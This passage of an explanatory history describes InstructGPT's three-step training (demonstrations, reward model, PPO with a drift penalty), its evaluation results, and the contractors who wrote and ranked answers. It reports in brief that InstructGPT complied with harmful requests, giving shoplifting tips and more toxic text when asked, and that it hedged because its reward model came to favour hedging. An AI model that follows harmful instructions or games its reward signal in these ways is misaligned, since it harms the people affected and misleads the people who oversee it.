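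Only differences between scores affect the loss, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. The researchers fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the annotators' own demonstrations averaged 0. A positive score therefore means, roughly, that the reward model rates an answer above a typical human-written one. This interpretation is less reliable for a single prompt, because the model never trained on comparisons between answers to different prompts.

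To test how well the reward models' scores matched people's choices, the researchers divided the annotators into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of annotators they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6 percent of the time. Annotators agreed with one another in about 73 percent of cases, so the models could hardly have done much better.

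Ouyang and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about the reward model's origin. In the main text, they write that it started as a model from step 1, but in the appendix they write that the final version started as a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on public academic datasets. They made this choice "mostly for historical reasons" and report that it made little difference.

### Step 3: training against the scores

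Once the reward model was built, training could continue without people. WebGPT had used its reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, so it had to generate 64 answers to every question. Reinforcement learning instead does the extra computation during training, changing the language model so that its first answer is more likely to score well.

The algorithm was proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. "Policy" is the field's word for the model under training, and "proximal" refers to keeping each change small. For InstructGPT, one round worked like this:

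1. The software drew 512 customer prompts at random, and the model wrote an answer to each.
2. The reward model scored each finished answer.
3. The software subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model.
4. PPO adjusted the parameters to make the tokens of better-than-expected answers more likely and those of worse-than-expected answers less likely.

The expected reward comes from another model with 6 billion parameters, which started as a copy of the reward model and learned to estimate how much reward an answer would end up with. If the estimate is 0.5, training makes the answer's tokens more likely if it earns 1.2 and less likely if it earns −0.3. PPO also limits how much one batch of answers can change the model, by removing any benefit from shifting a token's probability by more than about 20 percent relative to its value when the model wrote the answer.

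The full run covered 256,000 answers, so each of the 31,144 prompts came up about eight times, and the model usually wrote a different answer each time. Unlike in step 1, it was learning from its own answers, including the bad ones. The demonstrations used in step 1 couldn't show which of the model's own habits people disliked.

Step 3 started from a separate model, not the one trained for 16 passes. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for two passes through the demonstrations, with 10 percent ordinary pretraining text mixed in. They had tried one and two passes with different amounts of pretraining text, and found that the 10 percent helped but the final result did not depend much on these choices.

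#### The penalty for drifting

To avoid the decline that OpenAI had seen when it pushed a summarization model too hard toward high scores, the researchers charged the model for moving away from its starting point. The net reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) − β × log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer, and p₀ is the probability that the supervised model from the start of step 3 gives to it. The coefficient β sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from that supervised model, and for InstructGPT it was 0.02.

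Suppose a 50-token answer has a score of 1.5, and the model under training gives each token 1.5 times the probability that the supervised model does. Over the whole answer, the ratio is 1.5⁵⁰, which is more than 600 million, but its logarithm is only 50 × log 1.5, or about 20.3. The penalty is 0.02 × 20.3 ≈ 0.41, and the net reward is 1.5 − 0.41 = 1.09.

Suppose the model finds another answer of the same length that scores 1.7, but gives each token twice the probability that the supervised model does. The logarithm is 34.7, the penalty is 0.69, and the net reward is 1.01. This second answer has a higher score than the first but a lower net reward. An answer that is less likely than it was under the supervised model gets a small bonus instead of a penalty. The average of the logarithm over all the answers the model writes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Anthropic's researchers also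 used to train a prompt into a model.

The researchers tested different values of β by having people rate the answers. Values of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best. Ratings were poor with no penalty and also with β at 2, where the penalty was so large that the model could hardly change. At that setting, the first answer in the example would have had a penalty of about 41 against a score of 1.5.

#### Mixing in pretraining text

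Early versions of step 3 made the models worse at some things that GPT-3 had been able to do. OpenAI called this an "alignment tax", and warned that developers would be less likely to adopt a method that carried one. The researchers' remedy was to keep training on GPT-3's old material at the same time. With this addition, the quantity that training increases becomes

average of [ r(x, y) − β × log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ) ] + γ × average of log p(z)

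where z is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The last term is ordinary next-token prediction, and γ, which the researchers set to 27.8, determines how much it counts. For every answer that the model wrote, it also trained on eight pieces of pretraining text, which doubled the training time. When the researchers tried four pieces instead of eight, the model often became steadily worse at predicting such text.

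In the paper, InstructGPT normally refers to models trained with this mixture. The table shows the largest models' scores on four academic tests, with no worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between rows.

| Test | GPT-3 | After step 1 | PPO without pretraining text | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a paragraph) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
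| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Mixing in the old text recovered most of the performance the model had lost during PPO in translation and on SQuAD, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag. OpenAI concluded in its announcement that "we don't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities". The DROP results support this less well. Most of the loss there was already present after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and the mixture barely reduced it. The model had apparently kept the ability, though. With a few solved examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 33.3 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 35.3, so much of the gap in the table may come from the form of the answers.

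A stronger drift penalty could not replace the pretraining text. On their smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the researchers raised β to 100 times its usual value and measured drift from the original GPT-3 instead of the supervised model. The declines in performance on SQuAD and DROP remained, and the reward fell sharply. One possible reason is that the penalty applies only to answers the model writes to customers' prompts. It does not penalize changes in how the model handles other text, such as a reading test, and the pretraining data covers far more of that text.

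### The models that customers received

On January 27, 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models were the new default in its API and said it had trained them using the three steps. In a footnote, it added that the versions available to customers were trained on the same human data but with a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe later.

That method turned out to be supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI trained text-davinci-001, the API name of an InstructGPT model built on GPT-3, with a technique named FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy". FeedME fine-tunes a model on demonstrations written by people and on model answers that annotators rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of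 Large Language Models* (2023), which draws on an index OpenAI published for researchers, gives the same description for the next model, text-davinci-002. Of these three models, OpenAI used PPO with a reward model only for the last, text-davinci-003.

FeedME still depends on human judgment, because annotators decide which machine-written answers are good enough to imitate. But it doesn't use the bad answers, and it needs neither a reward model nor a drift penalty. Andresen reports that Ouyang said in his talk that his team still used supervised learning "as a tool", but that "It's just not the main one". Supervised learning was, however, the only tool used for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002.

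People who compared these products could therefore easily misjudge the effect of reinforcement learning. Any improvement from GPT-3 to text-davinci-001 came from training the model to imitate answers, some of which a model had written. text-davinci-002 had a different base model, code-davinci-002, whose training data included billions of lines of computer code. OpenAI later called the models built on code-davinci-002 GPT-3.5. The change from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 was the closest thing to a public test of PPO.

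## 2022: how much the demonstrations and the rankings each contributed

OpenAI did not use reinforcement learning on text-davinci-001 or text-davinci-002, so its customers could not learn from either model what the method added. Its researchers, however, kept models from each step of training and tested them side by side. Ouyang and colleagues report the results in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

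### How annotators compared the models

The main test set contained 3,196 prompts from customers whose requests the researchers had kept out of training. For each prompt, an annotator read answers from several models, rated each one from 1 to 7, and marked faults such as invented facts or a failure to attempt the right task. The annotator then ranked the answers. The researchers used these judgments to calculate win rates, or how often annotators preferred one model's answer to another's.

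During training, annotators were instructed to put helpfulness first. In the final tests they were instructed to put truth and harmlessness first because, as Ouyang and colleagues write, "this is what we really care about". They could still prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or safe, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical advice or a loan. Annotators also had to guess what the customer had wanted, and they marked the intent of 7.9 percent of the test prompts as unclear.

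### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

Plain GPT-3 did worst. It improved considerably with the few-shot prompt that had won the researchers' contest. Fine-tuning on demonstrations did better than the prompt, and PPO did best. Mixing in pretraining text, which had mattered for academic tests, made little difference to these preferences. The table gives the results for the largest InstructGPT model against alternatives of the same size, with the margin of error in percentage points.

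| Alternative | How often annotators preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with the bare request | 85% (±3) |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% (±4) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations | 73% (±2) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN's data | 78% (±4) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0's data | 79% (±4) |

OpenAI could have gotten part of the improvement over plain GPT-3 by prompting GPT-3, without any training. InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85 to 71 percent when GPT-3 was given a prompt that took about an hour to find.

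Subtracting these numbers from one another doesn't show how much each stage contributed. InstructGPT won about as often against the demonstration model as against prompted GPT-3, although the researchers place the demonstration model clearly above prompted GPT-3. The FLAN results have the same problem. Annotators preferred the demonstration model to the FLAN model 70 percent of the time, and InstructGPT to the demonstration model 73 percent of the time. If each model had a fixed quality score, and preferences followed the formula used for the reward model, InstructGPT should have beaten the FLAN model about 87 percent of the time, but it won only 78 percent. People probably weigh different things when they compare different pairs of answers.

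The most direct evidence for the rankings is therefore the 73 percent figure, which compares InstructGPT with a model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. The test prompts, however, came from customers, whose requests had made up most of the data in the two later training steps but only a small part of it in supervised fine-tuning. So InstructGPT had the benefit of rankings, reinforcement learning, and far more practice on the kind of request in the test. Ouyang and colleagues report no experiment in which annotators wrote demonstrations for an equally large set of customer prompts, or spent the ranking hours on writing instead. The summarization project had not run such an experiment either, because of the cost. A smaller bias favored the demonstration model, since the researchers had used the reward model to pick its best version.

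The paper's best-known result is that annotators preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt. This is strong evidence that post-training as a whole helped, but the small model was trained with all three steps, so the result doesn't show how much the demonstrations and the rankings each contributed.

The small model was still less capable than the large GPT-3. With no worked examples in the prompt, it scored 55 percent on HellaSwag, against 78 for the large model, and 26 points in French-to-English translation, against 39. For many customer requests, an attempt at the task presumably mattered more than the larger model's extra ability. Someone who asks for a story, for example, will usually prefer a passable one to a list of further story assignments.

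The prompts may also have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. The researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before.

### A million academic examples against 13,000 demonstrations

The comparison with FLAN and T0 mainly tests the demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on each of these collections of academic tasks. The two versions they kept had each trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times as many as the 12,725 in OpenAI's supervised set. More examples would probably not have helped, because the FLAN model's reward-model scores stopped rising after about 400,000.

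Annotators rated the FLAN and T0 models above plain GPT-3 and about level with prompted GPT-3. But they preferred the FLAN model to the model trained on OpenAI's demonstrations only 30 percent of the time, and the T0 model only 27 percent. Ouyang and colleagues call this "slightly worse", which seems to understate the gap.

The paper gives two reasons for the difference. Academic datasets favor tasks that software can score, while customers mostly asked for open-ended writing and ideas. Such datasets also can't easily match the variety of real requests. Since all three models had learned by supervised fine-tuning from the same base model, the choice of examples clearly mattered a great deal, with or without rankings. OpenAI had an advantage because its annotators had written for the kinds of uses that customers described, while the academic data had no connection to the test.

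### Different stages changed different things

Overall preference hides some large differences between the stages. OpenAI included a chart in its January 2022 announcement that breaks the results down:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts (lower is better) | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22% | 21% | 41% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81% | 88% | 90% |
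| Toxicity score from 0 to 1 (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

The first row covers tasks like summarization, where an answer should contain nothing that isn't in the source. GPT-3 invented facts in 41 percent of cases and InstructGPT in 21 percent, which the paper presents as a benefit of InstructGPT's training. But the rate was only 8 percent for the model trained on demonstrations alone, so on this measure all of the improvement came from the demonstrations, and the later steps reversed some of it.

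One likely reason is the length of the answers. Most of the demonstrations were very short, and a model that has learned to write very short answers has little room to make things up. Rankings that put helpfulness first may then have rewarded fuller answers, including some with invented details. If so, part of what annotators liked about InstructGPT also made it less accurate.

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, shows the reverse pattern. In OpenAI's chart, demonstrations made no difference to the score, which doubled after the later steps. It is less clear how much the models really improved. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but in the results section they call the improvements in human ratings "small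 but significant". In the acknowledgments, they thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores exaggerated the gains from PPO, which may explain the difference. The smallest InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

The toxicity scores come from software that rated how the models continued given sentences, some of which were already offensive. The chart shows the scores when the prompt also asked for a polite and respectful continuation. In that case, training on the demonstrations produced nearly all of the improvement. Without the request, InstructGPT scored 0.234, no better than GPT-3 at 0.231. When the researchers asked for "maximally biased and offensive language", GPT-3 scored 0.285, the demonstration model 0.256 and InstructGPT 0.400. PPO had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful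 ones. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT suggested hiding food in clothes and swapping bar codes.

To measure bias, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differed in one detail, such as whether a mechanic was "he" or "she", and checked how evenly a model divided its probability between them. By this measure InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT divided its probability less evenly, perhaps because training had made it more certain of its choices, whether or not they matched a stereotype.

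Some scores on academic tests fell, but others rose. On RTE, where a model must judge whether a passage supports a conclusion, GPT-3 got 56 percent right, the demonstration model 57, and the PPO model 70, or 67 with pretraining text mixed in. On QuAC, a set of questions asked in sequence about a paragraph, the demonstrations raised the score from 42.6 to 45.2, and PPO then lowered it to 34.5. When pretraining text was mixed into the PPO training, the score was 41.6.

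InstructGPT also hedged on questions with obvious answers, a flaw that Ouyang and colleagues attribute partly to the rankings. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it wrote that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and went on to discuss the density of the cannonball. OpenAI had told annotators to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the researchers suspect that the reward model learned to favor hedging as a result.

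### A small share of the computing

Researchers measure large training runs in petaflop/s-days. One is the work of a computer that performs a quadrillion (10¹⁵) calculations per second for a day. For the largest models, Ouyang and colleagues give these figures:

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
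| PPO with pretraining text | 60 | 1.6% |

OpenAI drew two conclusions from this. In its announcement, the company argued that the training unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had. In the paper, its researchers wrote that for their customers' tasks, post-training improved the model more than making it a hundred times larger did, so spending more on post-training made better sense than training larger models.

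These conclusions are compatible, but neither implies that 1.6 percent of the computing should get 1.6 percent of the credit. That would be true only if every unit of computing added the same amount of usefulness, regardless of what came before it. The demonstrations contained far too little text to teach a model English from scratch, so the later steps would have produced nothing useful without pretraining. Without the later steps, GPT-3 did worse than a model less than a hundredth of its size that had gone through them. Each stage depended on the other for most of its value. How much credit post-training deserves depends on what it is compared with, such as no fine-tuning, a better prompt, or a larger base model. The computing figures also leave out the annotators' work, which was scarcer than computing.

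### The people who judged the results

About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the answers for the reward model, and judged the finished models in the main tests. Using the same group for training and testing favors PPO, the last step of training, more than supervised fine-tuning, because PPO optimized InstructGPT for the group's approval, while supervised fine-tuning only trained it to copy their answers.

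To check whether the preference for InstructGPT extended beyond the annotators who had helped train it, OpenAI hired a separate group from the same suppliers, Upwork and Scale. This group had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test that the original annotators passed. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. They agreed with one another 77 percent of the time, slightly more than the original annotators did, so their preferences were not simply random.

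The check makes it unlikely that InstructGPT had only learned the quirks of a few individuals, but it can't rule out a bias that both groups shared. The new annotators came from the same labor market and, like the original group, judged answers to other people's requests. The customers who sent the prompts did not rate the answers, though they would have known best whether a suggested email or product description was useful.

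### text-davinci-002 without reinforcement learning

For much of 2022, people outside OpenAI tended to assume that the instruction-following models in its API had been through the full training method. OpenAI encouraged this assumption by using the name InstructGPT in its announcement for both the models in the paper and those on sale. OpenAI mentioned the difference in training only in a footnote.

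*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, originally had a title that attributed some odd behavior of text-davinci-002 to RLHF. "Mode collapse" is a model's tendency to give nearly the same output every time. In a follow-up, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the author apologized for spreading the mistake. The author had discussed the behavior with dozens of people over months, and none had objected. A reply to the follow-up cites OpenAI's index of models for researchers as the answer to how the model was trained. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* cites the same index and describes the training as supervised. Scale supplied human feedback to OpenAI, so it was in a position to know.

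So OpenAI could offer customers an instruction-following model trained without PPO, as it had already done with the first InstructGPT model. The odd behavior, whatever its cause, could also arise without PPO.

text-davinci-002 does not show what demonstrations can do on their own, because its training also included top-rated answers from other models. According to the *Update*, Jan Leike said these were "a mix of previously trained models", with very few if any samples from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those models. If some of them had been through PPO, text-davinci-002 could have picked up its effects by imitating their answers. Even if none had, human ratings had selected those answers. text-davinci-002 also had a new base model, which accounts for an unknown part of its improvement over GPT-3.

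### Anthropic's assistant without demonstrations

In April 2022, researchers at Anthropic published a training method that had no supervised stage using answers written by contractors. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes models with up to 52 billion parameters and lists as a difference from InstructGPT that "our finetuning occurs purely through RL".

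Crowd workers instead talked to a model about any text-only task. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic's later paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) confirms that the models wrote both responses in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it for reinforcement learning. About once a week they gave the crowd workers an improved model, so that later comparisons were between better responses.

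According to *Constitutional AI*, this training significantly improved the models' ability to follow instructions. Bai and colleagues also hired professional writers to write conversations with a high-quality assistant. Crowd workers preferred the model's responses to the writers' about 57 percent of the time, close to WebGPT's 56 percent against its demonstrators. Bai and colleagues warn that this result may not hold for real-world tasks, and note that nobody was trying to make the model fail. It is still some evidence that comparisons can make a model's answers better than the ones people would have written for it.

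TruthfulQA scores rose with reinforcement learning from human preferences in Anthropic's larger models, which fits OpenAI's finding that the improvement came after the demonstrations. Only Anthropic's smaller models lost ability on academic tests, a problem OpenAI had treated by mixing in pretraining text. Anthropic's models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on these tests than their base models when the prompt had no worked examples, and equally well when it had some. The training therefore doesn't always cause this loss, known as an "alignment tax", but the two companies' models and data differed in too many ways to tell why it occurred in OpenAI's models.

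The starting model had learned from some written examples through context distillation, Anthropic's method of training a prompt into a model. In the company's earlier experiments, the conversations in that prompt were roughly one percent as long as OpenAI's demonstrations. Bai and colleagues consider context distillation "much more like simple prompting" than supervised learning. In their view, the only essential steps are to collect human feedback, train a reward model on it, and apply reinforcement learning. OpenAI had taken only the first of these steps for text-davinci-002.

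## 2020–2023: the contractors who wrote and ranked the answers

Anthropic and OpenAI differed over which training steps were essential, but both had to pay people to judge their models' answers. OpenAI describes the team it hired for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and thanks 39 annotators by name. It has disclosed much less about the contractors who worked on its later models, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from journalists.

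### Hiring people who agreed with the researchers

Customers could ask the models about anything, including sex, politics and violence, so the researchers wanted annotators who would notice sensitive material and handle it well. They gave candidates from Upwork and Scale a screening test with four parts:

- Candidates marked which texts in a collection were sensitive, and the researchers compared the results with their own.
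- They ranked several answers to the same customer prompt, and the researchers again checked how often they agreed.
- They wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for tact, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize offensive text.

Candidates needed to agree with the researchers at least 75 percent of the time on the first two parts and average 6 out of 7 on the third. These cutoffs were flexible, and the researchers used their judgment to make the final choice from results without names. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they included the last part to help them build a team that could recognize offensive text about many kinds of people.

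The researchers deliberately kept the team to about 40 full-time workers so they could train newcomers, answer questions about odd cases in a shared chat room, and rewrite instructions that annotators found confusing. OpenAI's first summarization project had suffered from the lack of that contact. The drawback was that a few dozen people supplied the judgments for a model that all of OpenAI's customers would use.

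### From a prompt to a finished answer

Before writing a demonstration, an annotator had to work out what the prompt's writer wanted. Some prompts stated the task explicitly, such as the request for a sentence containing "serendipity". Others only implied it, for instance by giving the first line of a story. Annotators could skip a task if it was very unclear.

The annotator then had to decide what the prompt left open, such as the sentence's length and whether it should make the word's meaning clear. The finished sentence, about Margaret and Tom, describes a chance meeting and calls it fortunate, so it fits the definition. The answer has no greeting, doesn't repeat the request, and doesn't offer to write another sentence. By imitating thousands of such examples, the model could also pick up habits that no single prompt had asked for, such as getting straight to the point.

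Annotators used a web page that showed a prompt and one answer at a time. They rated each answer and clicked yes or no on questions such as whether it gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. They then ranked the answers, and OpenAI encouraged them to declare a tie when two seemed about equally good.

In the screenshots that Ouyang and colleagues published, the task is to summarize a news article about parrots. According to one summary, parrots can understand numbers up to six, and according to another, they easily imitate human speech. Both are fluent, so an annotator has to read the article to tell which is accurate. OpenAI generally told annotators to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, though they sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak.

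### How the instructions shaped the model

OpenAI revised its written instructions throughout the project. The version for the final tests used examples to explain "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless". A helpful answer responds to what people meant to ask, even if they worded it badly, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer points out that she didn't. The instructions list "It's not totally clear" as a bad reply to that question. In borderline cases, annotators were supposed to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

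So the researchers knew that a vague answer could mislead. Their rule about rewarding humility may still have led to InstructGPT's hedging about the cannonball and the pumpkin, because a ranking does not include the annotator's reasons. If annotators often preferred cautious answers to questions that really are uncertain, the reward model may have learned to reward phrases like "there is no clear answer" on every question, since those phrases are probably easier for it to detect than whether a question has a clear answer.

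Not every fault in InstructGPT's answers came from the instructions. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, then added that no hard scientific evidence supported them. The hedging fits the rule about humility, but the researchers attribute the model's acceptance of the premise to the training prompts, few of which contained a false assumption.

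The rule that put helpfulness first during training had a larger effect. Ouyang and colleagues write that the model's greatest limitation is perhaps that it usually does what users ask, even when this could cause harm. They had left refusals for later because they found it hard to say what a model should refuse. For example, a customer might want offensive text to train software that detects it. Earlier in the project, they had asked annotators to mark answers that were "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text.

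### What 73 percent agreement means

When two of the annotators judged the same pair of answers, they agreed 72.6 percent of the time. They would have agreed half the time if they had chosen at random, so their judgments had a good deal in common.

One possibility is that every pair has a better answer, and annotators sometimes miss it. If each annotator independently picks the better answer with probability p, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

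p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726

This gives a p of about 0.84, which means that each annotator gets roughly one judgment in six wrong. Another possibility is that annotators always agree on some pairs but are evenly split on the rest, because they want different things. If s is the share of pairs on which they always agree, then

s + (1 − s) / 2 = 0.726

and s is about 0.45. In that case, annotators are evenly divided on more than half of the pairs.

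Disagreements between annotators probably come from both random mistakes and real differences in taste, which affect training differently. Random mistakes tend to cancel out when a reward model learns from many judgments, so its scores can be more reliable than a single annotator's. When tastes really differ, there is no shared preference to learn, so the model can only score the two answers about equally or favor the side that supplied slightly more of the data.

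OpenAI would have needed many people to judge the same pairs to tell mistakes from differences in taste, but it usually paid for only one judgment per comparison to save money. On a fixed budget, each second opinion would have meant one fewer new comparison for the reward model to learn from. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that several judgments of the same example would have helped them find where annotators disagree. They add that the average preference may be the wrong target anyway. For instance, a developer might want to give more weight to annotators from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group.

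### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues name the annotators, themselves and OpenAI's customers as the people whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. Researchers often describe this kind of training more generally, as teaching a model "human preferences".

OpenAI sent a voluntary, anonymous survey to the annotators who wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers, and 19 replied. The published percentages for nationality work out to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person from each of seven other countries, including Albania, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, and 17 had a university degree. The paper describes the group as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, although Bangladesh is in South Asia. Fewer than half of the annotators replied, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the whole team.

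The researchers probably had more influence than the annotators on questions the rules covered, though it was less direct. They selected annotators who already tended to agree with them, wrote the instructions, and settled difficult cases in the chat room. An annotator who liked long, chatty answers was still supposed to mark down one that rambled.

Customers determined much of what the model practiced on in the later training steps. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which tilted the group toward people those employees knew. Customers' interests could also conflict with those of their users. For example, a company that built a product on the model might want to keep people on its platform for as long as possible, even if those people would rather finish quickly and leave. Annotators couldn't notice such a conflict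 because they couldn't see where an answer would appear.

No one asked for the views of the people who used those products, or of anyone else the products affected. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim to have chosen the right people to learn from. They argue that no model can match everyone's preferences at once, and suggest that developers might one day train models that different groups could adjust to their own values.

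### Fifteen dollars an hour in Kansas City

OpenAI's survey also found that all 19 responding annotators were glad they had done the job. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair, and the other two were neutral. Six found the work repetitive. However, the respondents had all chosen to reply to a survey from the company that was paying for their work. Ouyang and colleagues do not report the pay.

One of the annotators they thank is Alexej Savreux, whom NBC News interviewed for *The AI revolution is powered by these contractors making $15 an hour* (2023). Savreux, a 34-year-old in Kansas City, had previously made fast-food sandwiches, hauled junk and done sound work for theaters. For companies including OpenAI, he had labeled photos and predicted what text an app should produce next. The work paid $15 an hour or more, without benefits such as health insurance. He said this work and a job at a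 sandwich chain had helped him out of homelessness.

The other contractor in the story, Jatin Kumar, was a computer science graduate in Texas. According to TechSpot, he saw the work as a great opportunity to watch the technology develop and help make it more useful. Both men described the job more favorably than the headline might suggest, but they were only two members of a much larger workforce. Semafor reported in January 2023, according to NBC News, that OpenAI had hired about 1,000 remote contractors in places like Eastern Europe and Latin America, some to label data and others to help train its models on software engineering tasks. OpenAI told NBC that nobody was available to answer questions about its contractors.

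### Remotasks and Surge AI

A month later, the journalist Josh Dzieza published *AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023), based on six months of interviews with more than two dozen annotators around the world. *AI Is a Lot of Work* describes how Scale, one of OpenAI's suppliers, found many of its workers through a website, Remotasks. Neither company's site mentioned the other, and most of the annotators Dzieza met did not know that Scale was behind Remotasks. Scale attributed the separate name to its clients' demands for confidentiality. Projects had code names such as Crab Generation and Pillbox Bratwurst.

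Remotasks mostly paid by the task, from a few cents to several dollars. Annotators in the United States generally earned $10 to $25 an hour. In Kenya, the usual rate was $5 to $10 an hour when Remotasks arrived, but by early 2023 the annotators Dzieza spoke with were earning $1 to $3. Scale told him that it considered the skills required and the local cost of living to pay fairly.

Annotators complained most about how irregular the work was. They could spend hours on unpaid training and long instructions, complete a dozen paid tasks, and then find that the project had ended. Victor, who had started on Remotasks as a student in Nairobi, woke about every three hours at night to check for new tasks. He once worked for 36 hours without sleep, labeling elbows, knees and heads in pictures of crowds.

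Much of this work had nothing to do with chatbots, but Dzieza found that the instructions for one of Victor's tasks were nearly identical to OpenAI's, and concluded that Victor had probably helped train ChatGPT for about $3 an hour. This is plausible, since OpenAI was a customer of Scale. But OpenAI had put its instructions online with the InstructGPT paper, so another company could have copied them.

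Chatbot work usually paid better than labeling pictures. A woman in Texas whom Dzieza calls Anna earned about $14 an hour, plus bonuses, for talking all day to Sparrow, a chatbot made by OpenAI's competitor Google DeepMind. After each of her messages, she chose the better of two replies and explained why. When both were bad, DeepMind encouraged her to write a better one, which she did about half the time. People in the industry told Dzieza that a basic judgment of this kind sold for about $1, while a written example from a specialist could cost hundreds of dollars.

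OpenAI was also a customer of Surge AI, which had supplied most of WebGPT's contractors. Surge AI appeared to recruit through several plain websites that did not mention its name, and its chief executive, Edwin Chen, would neither confirm nor deny the connection. The workers Dzieza interviewed there, most of them in the United States, earned $15 to $30 an hour and were paid for their training. One invented situations to trick chatbots into giving dangerous advice and had technical conversations about science. He enjoyed the work but stopped after four hours at a time because he made mistakes when tired.

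Low pay and weak supervision could also spoil the data. One Kenyan annotator told Dzieza that he ran several accounts in several countries and used ChatGPT to finish $10 tasks in minutes. When they spoke, he was having it rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria. The company that bought those ratings presumably thought a person had made them. Hiding this would have been much harder in a team of 40 people who talked to the researchers every day.

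There is no reliable count of the people who did this work. Dzieza told NPR Illinois (2023) that people in the industry considered "millions" a safe estimate, but that estimate covers labeling of every kind, from self-driving cars to customer service calls.

### The workers at Sama

The best-known workers in ChatGPT's history labeled text rather than writing or ranking answers. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, described about three dozen people in Kenya who worked for the outsourcing company Sama. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, many of which described sexual abuse, violence or hate speech in graphic detail, and the workers labeled each one by type.

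OpenAI used these labels to train a separate program to detect such material. The program could check ChatGPT's output before a user saw it and help remove toxic text from the training data of later models. Perrigo does not report that the workers at Sama wrote answers for ChatGPT to imitate or ranked its replies.

The group at Sama and the annotators thanked in the InstructGPT paper did different work for different pay, but later articles often confused the two. *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* (Kantrowitz, 2023), for instance, appeared with a summary saying that workers in Nairobi had "trained OpenAI's GPT models". The confusion is understandable because OpenAI had two small teams of contractors of about the same size, and Kenyans like Victor may also have rated chatbot answers through Remotasks.

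Most of the workers were at the most junior level, with a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings (about $170) a month. They received around $70 more a month because the material was so explicit. Perrigo calculated that they earned $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax, and that senior workers who checked the labels could earn up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Sama told TIME that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid the higher amounts. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, which Sama said also had to cover its offices, benefits and supervisors.

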